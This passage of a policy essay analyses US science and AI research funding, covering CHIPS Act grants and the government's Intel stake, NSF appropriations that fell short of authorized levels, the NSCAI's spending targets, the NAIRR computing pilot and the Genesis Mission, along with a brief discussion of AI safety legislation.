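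Congress did not repeal the law as Trump had asked, but the administration changed what companies had to give for the money. Intel had been due up to $11 billion and had received about $2.2 billion when the Commerce Department put the rest on hold in March 2025. That August, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026), a department lawyer offered to release $8.9 billion in return for about a tenth of the company's stock. He told Intel that its board was free to refuse, but that refusal "will have consequences" he couldn't predict. The board described the terms as unattractive in its minutes but approved them within days, and Intel announced a "historic agreement."

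That account comes from documents in a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment. The Justice Department argues that the 2022 law expressly allows such deals. Taylor-Kale (2026), a former defense official responsible for the industrial base, disagreed in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*. She wrote that Congress had failed to check an "elastic" reading of federal law, and she welcomed the lawsuit as a way to do so. A judge will hear the case on December 10, 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*.

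The government's Intel shares were worth nearly $25 billion in late November, almost three times what it paid. That is a good return for taxpayers, but it doesn't show that the grants worked. Congress offered the money to get factories built, and the government could have made the same profit by buying the shares on the stock market. The deal may also make the next program more expensive, because a company deciding whether to build in Ohio now has to allow for the chance that a later administration will ask for a tenth of its stock.

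In August 2025 the Commerce Department also moved to take back up to $7.4 billion in research money from Natcast, the nonprofit that was to run the CHIPS Act's main chip research center. Congress had appropriated the money in advance, which protected the program from later Congresses but much less from a later president.

### Four laws, four shortfalls

The science half of the act depended on yearly appropriations, as the COMPETES Acts had. The table below totals the Congressional Research Service's yearly figures for NSF under each of the four laws.

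| Law and years covered | Authorized | Appropriated | Share | Change in yearly budget after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF Authorization Act of 2002 (2003–2007) | $37.7 billion | $27.9 billion | 74% | +7% |
| America COMPETES Act of 2007 (2008–2010) | $22.1 billion | $19.5 billion | 88% (102% with the stimulus) | +12% |
| COMPETES renewal of 2010 (2011–2013) | $23.5 billion | $20.7 billion | 88% | −5% |
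| CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (2023–2025) | $44.3 billion | $27.0 billion | 61% (63% with a 2023 supplement) | −7% |

(The last column compares the final year in each row with the year before the first, leaving out the stimulus and the supplement.)

The share of authorized money that Congress provides is a poor measure of how well a law worked, because it depends on how much the law authorized. Congress provided 88% of the money authorized in the 2010 act, although NSF's budget shrank, and 74% of the money authorized in the 2002 act, although NSF's budget grew. Congress could reach 100% by authorizing only what it already planned to spend. The 2022 act was far more ambitious than the others, with an increase of 35% in its first year compared with 8% in the 2010 act, so a low share was likely. But NSF's purchasing power also fell, and the high target doesn't explain that.

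The shortfall began within months. For 2023 Congress gave NSF about $1 billion more than the year before, but the entire increase came from a one-time supplement. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update* found that NSF, the Office of Science and NIST together received $19.6 billion, 12% less than authorized. NIST's total was $103 million above its target, but it included $395 million for projects that individual members of Congress had picked, mostly construction. Without that money, NIST was 19% short. A program of regional technology hubs, authorized at $10 billion over five years, received $500 million.

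Biden did not ask for full funding either. His 2024 request for NSF was $11.3 billion, 28% below the authorized level. Then came another fight over the federal debt limit, which ended in June 2023 with caps on spending, much as the 2011 fight had. NSF received $9.06 billion in 2024 and the same again in 2025. (Trump canceled $234 million of the 2025 money, which was for large research facilities.)

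For 2026 Trump requested $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a cut of 57%. Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to Widder (2026), in *IMHO*. This was more than twice the president's request but only about 49% of the $17.8 billion that the 2022 law had authorized. Widder, a longtime advocate for NSF, wrote in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) that authorization laws had given the agency many duties without the money to carry them out, but that the appropriations committees "never stopped defending it." The appropriators look at fault when their funding is compared with the authorized budget, but they did more than anyone else to keep the agency running.

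The last authorized year is 2027, at $18.9 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $8.8 billion. McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) reports that House appropriators backed a 20% cut, which would leave about $7 billion. Neither bill has become law. A stopgap keeps agencies open until December 11, and a Senate appropriator quoted in Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) expected another one to last until February or March.

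If NSF's budget had stayed at its 2022 level of $8.8 billion, the agency would have received about $44.2 billion from 2023 to 2027. The law authorized $81 billion, or $36.8 billion more. With the Senate's figure for 2027, NSF will have received about $1.4 billion of that increase, or 4%, mostly from the 2023 supplement. With the House's figure, it will have received slightly less than a frozen budget would have provided. By comparison, NSF received nearly half of the increase that the COMPETES Acts authorized between 2008 and 2012.

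### Technology or basic research?

Congress also had to decide what kind of research to fund. Most NSF grants are investigator-led, meaning scientists propose their own questions and other scientists judge the proposals. Schumer and Young wanted the new directorate to concentrate on technologies that mattered to industry and to competition with China. They named their bill the Endless Frontier Act, after Vannevar Bush's 1945 report "Science, the Endless Frontier", although Bush had wanted scientists to choose their own subjects.

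The directorate's share shrank as the bill moved through Congress, from $100 billion in the first version to $29 billion in the Senate-passed bill and $20 billion in the law. The law authorized another $61 billion for the rest of NSF. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favors industrial policy, objected that universities had steered money away from the directorate and toward research they already did. The objection is plausible, since university departments had an interest in the outcome and the final split suited them. But senators with national laboratories in their states also claimed a share, and the Senate bill included about $17 billion for the Department of Energy.

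The think tank argues more broadly that the United States already produces excellent science but often fails to turn it into products. Scientists publish basic research openly, so a Chinese company can use an American discovery as easily as an American company can. On this view, another physics paper does little for competitiveness unless someone nearby can build a business on it.

The same openness is the main reason for governments to pay for basic research. A company that can't keep the benefits to itself, and may wait decades for them, will usually spend its money elsewhere. The results are also hard to predict, so a list of key technologies can leave out research that later proves useful. In the 1960s NSF helped fund the biologist Thomas Brock's study of bacteria in Yellowstone's hot springs. An enzyme from one of these bacteria later made it practical to copy DNA quickly, a technique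 now used in most biology laboratories and many medical tests.

NSF also receives more good proposals than it can fund. In 2020 it turned down more than 4,000 that reviewers had rated "Very Good" or better, worth $3.9 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some of these would have produced nothing useful, but the agency could have spent a large budget increase without lowering its standards much.

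On paper, the 2022 law settled the dispute by promising more to both sides, but without the money, one side's gain had to come from the other. When the spending caps took effect in 2024, the technology directorate lost the most, falling from about $880 million to $618 million. By 2026 it had risen to $901 million, while NSF's main research account was the same as in 2024. Widder calculated that the six older research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%, over those two years. Biology lost 27% and the social sciences 40%. All six fell more than 5% below their 2024 levels, although Congress had directed that none should.

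The technology directorate's gain explains only about a third of those losses. Most of the remaining money went to programs that span several fields, to polar research and to running the agency. In 2025, 41% of the directorate's money went to small businesses, as the law requires, largely through programs that NSF had moved there from other parts of the agency, so not all of it went to ambitious new technology. $901 million is also less than a quarter of the $3.8 billion authorized for the directorate in 2026, so supporters of directed research can fairly say that nobody has tried their idea at the intended scale.

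The evidence doesn't show which kind of research helps the economy more. The ARPA-E study by Goldstein and colleagues suggests that directed funding can lead to more patents, but it compared clean-technology firms with one another, not with university laboratories. The study is weak support for cutting biology by a quarter, particularly when NSF was already rejecting thousands of strong proposals.

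The list of key technologies has still affected what gets funded when money is short. The 2026 budget request would have cut NSF's funding by more than half, but it included $655 million for AI, 3% more than in 2024.

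## AI commissions and bills that follow the same pattern

Congress enacted its first major AI research law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, on January 1, 2021, nineteen months before the CHIPS and Science Act. It was part of the annual defense authorization law, which President Trump had vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI and Congress enacted over his veto. The act set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research. It authorized $868 million for NSF's AI work in 2021, rising to $1.06 billion in 2025, and $200 million for the Department of Energy, rising to $262 million over the same period.

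NSF's authorization grew by only about 5% a year, half the rate the 2005 committee had wanted, and appropriators could easily meet it at first. Peterson (2021) reported in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* that Congress had already let NSF spend the full authorized amount in 2021, twice what the agency had spent on AI in 2019. By 2024, however, NSF's AI budget was about $636 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. That was less than the act had authorized for 2021, although NSF may have changed what it counts as AI.

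### The commission's targets

Two months after the act passed, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018, called for far more. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. NSCAI's *The Final Report* gives its mandate as recommending ways of developing AI to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States." Several members worked for large technology companies, and two abstained from the chapter on research funding because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat.

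In the NSCAI summary, the commissioners warned that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion for federal AI research and called it a "modest down payment" on hundreds of billions more. They did not say whether this was an annual figure. Peterson assumed it was, and the commission's targets support that reading, because $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by 2026 and $8 billion for defense AI research by 2025 add up to $40 billion.

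The doubling path in NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) was much steeper than the one from 2005. The commission wanted non-defense AI research to double every year, not every seven, from a base of $1 billion in 2020. (Six doublings would actually give $64 billion in 2026, so the schedule only works if the first one comes in 2022.)

| What the commission wanted | What followed |
|---|---|
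| $32 billion for non-defense AI research in 2026, which implies $16 billion in 2025 | About $3.3 billion in 2025 |
| A National Technology Foundation with $20 billion a year by 2026 | No new agency; $901 million in 2026 for NSF's technology directorate |
| $30 million a year, at first, for a shared computing service | $30 million in 2026 |
| "Perhaps $35 billion" for chip manufacturing | $39 billion in grants, plus a tax credit |

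The $3.3 billion figure, about a fifth of the target for that year, comes from *Innovation Lightbulb*, a series by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Another think tank, the Atlantic Council, found that federal AI research funding had stayed at around $3.3 billion for four years.

Congress met the commission's figures only for the cheapest item in the table and for chips, which had industry backing. The commission can't take much credit for the chip money, since Congress had already authorized a chip program without funding it. But the commission is directly linked to the science half of the 2022 law, because Schumer first discussed the Endless Frontier Act at a conference it hosted in 2019.

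Schmidt and Work cited the 1956 law that funded the interstate highways to show that the country could afford the commission's proposals. The law is a better precedent for giving a program its own source of money. Congress paid for the highways with a fuel tax that went into a dedicated trust fund, so the builders did not have to compete with other programs for general revenue every year. The commission did not propose a dedicated source of money for AI research.

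The commission also made the Sputnik comparison explicitly. It began its case for a National Technology Foundation with the money Congress gave NSF after 1957, and it asked for a second National Defense Education Act. In a January 2021 draft, NSCAI credited the first education act with helping to win the Cold War and noted that college enrollment rose from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970. Much of that growth would have happened without the act, because the baby boomers were reaching college age. The commission was also inconsistent about the comparison, describing the AI race in its summary as "not like the space race to the moon."

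The commissioners used the phrase "gathering storm," but about foreign disinformation. It probably came from Churchill, whom Schmidt and Work paraphrased elsewhere, so it's poor evidence that the commissioners had the 2005 report in mind. The resemblance between the two reports is an inference from their contents, since both include a warning that a rival is about to overtake the country, steep targets for research spending, and plans for schools and visas.

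### Computing for universities

Studying large AI models requires specialized chips that few universities can afford in quantity. The 2020 act set up a task force to design a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers and students computing time, data and technical help. The NSCAI estimated that $30 million a year would be enough to start with. In January 2023 the task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, roughly fourteen times the NSCAI's estimate.

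NSF began a pilot in January 2024, using federal computers and donations from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. For 2026, the House committee offered the pilot $25 million (Council of Graduate Schools, *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025), and the Senate committee offered $30 million (Council of Graduate Schools, *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025). The final agreement provided $30 million, according to Federal Budget IQ, which is about 7% of the task force's yearly average. At roughly $30,000 per advanced AI chip, that would buy about 1,000 chips and leave nothing for electricity or staff, while the largest companies train their models on systems with 100,000 chips or more.

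The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR permanent. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (June 2026) requires NSF's director to set up the service only after deciding that the pilot has succeeded. The director may charge users fees but must offer some free access, in an amount that depends partly on appropriations. The text does not authorize a specific sum.

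The NAIRR bill sets no spending target, unlike the template, which has rising authorized budgets at its center. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 to 0, along with nine other AI bills. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered and then withdrew an amendment to raise the authorization for the government's AI testing center at NIST to $100 million. Without a target, NAIRR's appropriations can't fall short of one, but its supporters also have no figure to cite when they ask appropriators for more. That may be a small loss, since NSF's appropriations fell short of the targets in the last two authorization laws.

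Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a broader bill. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would combine NAIRR and the testing center with rules on the most advanced models, monitoring of AI's effects on workers, and a ban on many state AI laws. The draft includes the kind of highly contentious subjects that Congress left out of the COMPETES Act in 2007. Including them could win NAIRR votes from members who mainly want the other provisions, but NAIRR could also fail if the dispute over state laws blocks the bill.

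The 2022 law authorizes NSF's budgets only through fiscal 2027, and Widder wants Congress to change the agency's duties in the reauthorization that should follow.

### The Genesis Mission and the "New Golden Age"

In November 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which would combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data to train AI models for research. The order compared the effort to the Manhattan Project and gave the department 270 days to demonstrate the system on at least one scientific problem. An executive order can't appropriate money, and this one had no defined budget.

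Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, described the announcement of a first $293 million, which the administration presented as part of a competition with China. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, discussed $5 billion for the mission at a House hearing, while total federal research funding was set to fall, according to Scientific American. IANS (2026) reported that more than fifteen agencies were involved.

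The day before the hearing, Kratsios had sent Trump *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), a plan for American science as a whole. He argued that research had become slower and more bureaucratic even as funding grew. He wanted agencies to back individual scientists over established institutions, decide faster, and let a single reviewer champion an unusual proposal. He also recommended more agencies on the DARPA model, which ARPA-E already follows. None of his four main goals is a spending target.

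The letters at the front of that plan invoke Vannevar Bush's 1945 report, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program, but not Sputnik, the 2005 report or the COMPETES Acts. *A New Endless Frontier* (SCSP, 2026) also uses Bush's report as the starting point for an AI-age science policy. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to continue the NSCAI's work, published it on December 5, 2026. Bush may appeal as a model because he designed new institutions, whereas the 2005 committee mostly wanted to give existing ones more money.

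The closest recent match to the 2005 committee is a commission that the Atlantic Council convened. In *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the commission called for more federal research spending, immigration reform and better AI education. Its four honorary congressional co-chairs included Obernolte and Todd Young, who co-wrote the Endless Frontier Act. Thirteen of the nineteen commissioners came from technology and industrial companies, including Nvidia, Google and Anthropic. None was listed with a labor union or a university, although the 2005 committee included university presidents.

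In their summary, the commissioners argued from current competition and the speed of AI progress rather than from Sputnik or the COMPETES Acts, so the resemblance is again an inference. Their proposal for a national scorecard improves on the earlier model. It would track American AI competitiveness across six areas, including energy, talent and supply chains. The COMPETES Acts had nothing comparable, and in 2013 GAO declined to judge whether they had made the country more competitive. A scorecard would show whether the country's position had changed, but not whether a law was responsible.

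### How well the template fits AI

The economic argument for public research is that companies underfund work whose benefits they can't keep to themselves, and it applies to AI as much as to physics. CSIS gives interpretability (the study of how models work internally), cybersecurity and privacy as examples. Training researchers has the same problem, since a student whose doctorate a company pays for may join a rival after graduating. If only a few companies can afford to run experiments on large models, they also decide which questions get studied.

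CSIS also points out that federal agencies paid for the first AI program in the 1950s and the first chatbot in the 1960s. This history is weaker support for federal funding than it seems, because American companies also profited enormously from research that another government helped fund. Geoffrey Hinton did much of the work behind modern neural networks in Toronto, partly with Canadian public money, and Google hired him in 2013. The same gap between who funds research and who profits from it weakened the 2005 committee's argument about jobs. Still, some government had to pay, and the research might not happen if every country waited for the others.

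The AI warnings have united the parties about as much as the 2005 warning did. The science committee approved the CREATE AI Act unanimously in June, but its members split along party lines over research funding when Kratsios testified a month later. They agree that a shared computing service should exist but disagree about how much to spend on science. Congress was similarly divided over science spending in 2010.

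The strongest evidence against the template comes from the years since 2021. Federal AI research spending reached only a fifth of the commission's target, yet in June 2026 the Atlantic Council's commissioners wrote about how the United States could *keep* its lead. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times the federal research figure for 2025. The commission was wrong if it thought the lead depended on tens of billions in federal research money within five years. It could still be right about the 2030s, because basic research takes a long time to pay off and a shortage of trained researchers would take years to appear.

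Private money mostly pays for things that a science authorization doesn't cover, such as the advanced chips, data centers and electricity that companies need to build larger models. The Atlantic Council's commissioners recommended faster permits, new power plants and better transmission lines, but the House Science Committee can't rewrite most of the relevant laws, just as it couldn't change tax or immigration law in 2007. A bill that stays within the committee's jurisdiction will tend to fund research whether or not research is the main constraint.

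### The risks of speed

The COMPETES Acts rested on the assumption that faster research was good. That was reasonable for physics and teacher training, but AI research can also make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. The Atlantic Council's commissioners, who worked for some of the companies building such models, wrote that recent models such as Anthropic's Mythos were "fundamentally changing the global security landscape".

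Research laws can help with part of AI safety. The NSCAI wanted federal money for testing AI systems, making them harder to attack and assessing their risks. One of the bills the science committee approved in June would have the testing center study AI systems that carry out AI research themselves. Another would create a national database of AI flaws, but companies would report to it voluntarily. NSF can fund a better safety test and NIST can publish it, but neither agency can stop a company from releasing a model that fails.

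Some lawmakers have started with the risks. In 2023 Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo proposed a twenty-member commission, split evenly between the parties, to recommend how to regulate AI. The NSCAI had considered many of the same risks, but its mandate was to advance the technology. Lieu's commission would have first considered which uses needed rules and which agencies should enforce them.

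A joint committee of Congress would be a more powerful alternative. The best-known precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 with nine senators and nine representatives. It could write legislation itself, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed." For AI, such a committee could deal with research, chips, power and safety together. But the atomic committee became an enthusiastic promoter of nuclear power. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated the industry, and abolished the joint committee in 1977. An AI committee would also be tempted to promote its industry, especially if its members believed that every safety rule helped China.

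### "Reverse Sputnik"

Critics of the Trump administration have used the Sputnik comparison against it. The Stimson Center's *Reverse Sputnik* (2026) contrasts the spending surge after 1957 with current American cuts, made while China expands its research. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut NSF's funding by 53% and NASA's science budget by 42%. Eos reported that Kratsios did not mention that request in his plan for science. At the July hearing, Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, told him that new initiatives "mean nothing when agencies act capriciously" by canceling grants midway.

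Kratsios responds that the government should change what it funds because companies now fund so much research themselves. He put their research and development spending at around $700 billion a year, more than triple what government and higher education spend together. On this view, cutting university grants while expanding the Genesis Mission is consistent with wanting to win an AI race. The position is coherent, because if chips, power and private laboratories decide the race, NSF's total budget is a poor measure of how seriously the government takes it.

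But it depends on two claims that Kratsios has not established. The first is that science has slowed down under the present system. Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, called the evidence for this relatively weak. The second is that private money can fund the research that public money now funds. Most company spending goes into developing products, and CSIS argued that private capital cannot replace public investment in basic research.

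The details of the administration's 2026 budget request also make its priorities look less clear. The request spared NSF's AI programs but would have cut the agency's computer science directorate by 65%, semiconductor research by 54% and advanced manufacturing by 65%. Even with their budgets intact, AI programs still need students from computer science departments and chips to run their models.
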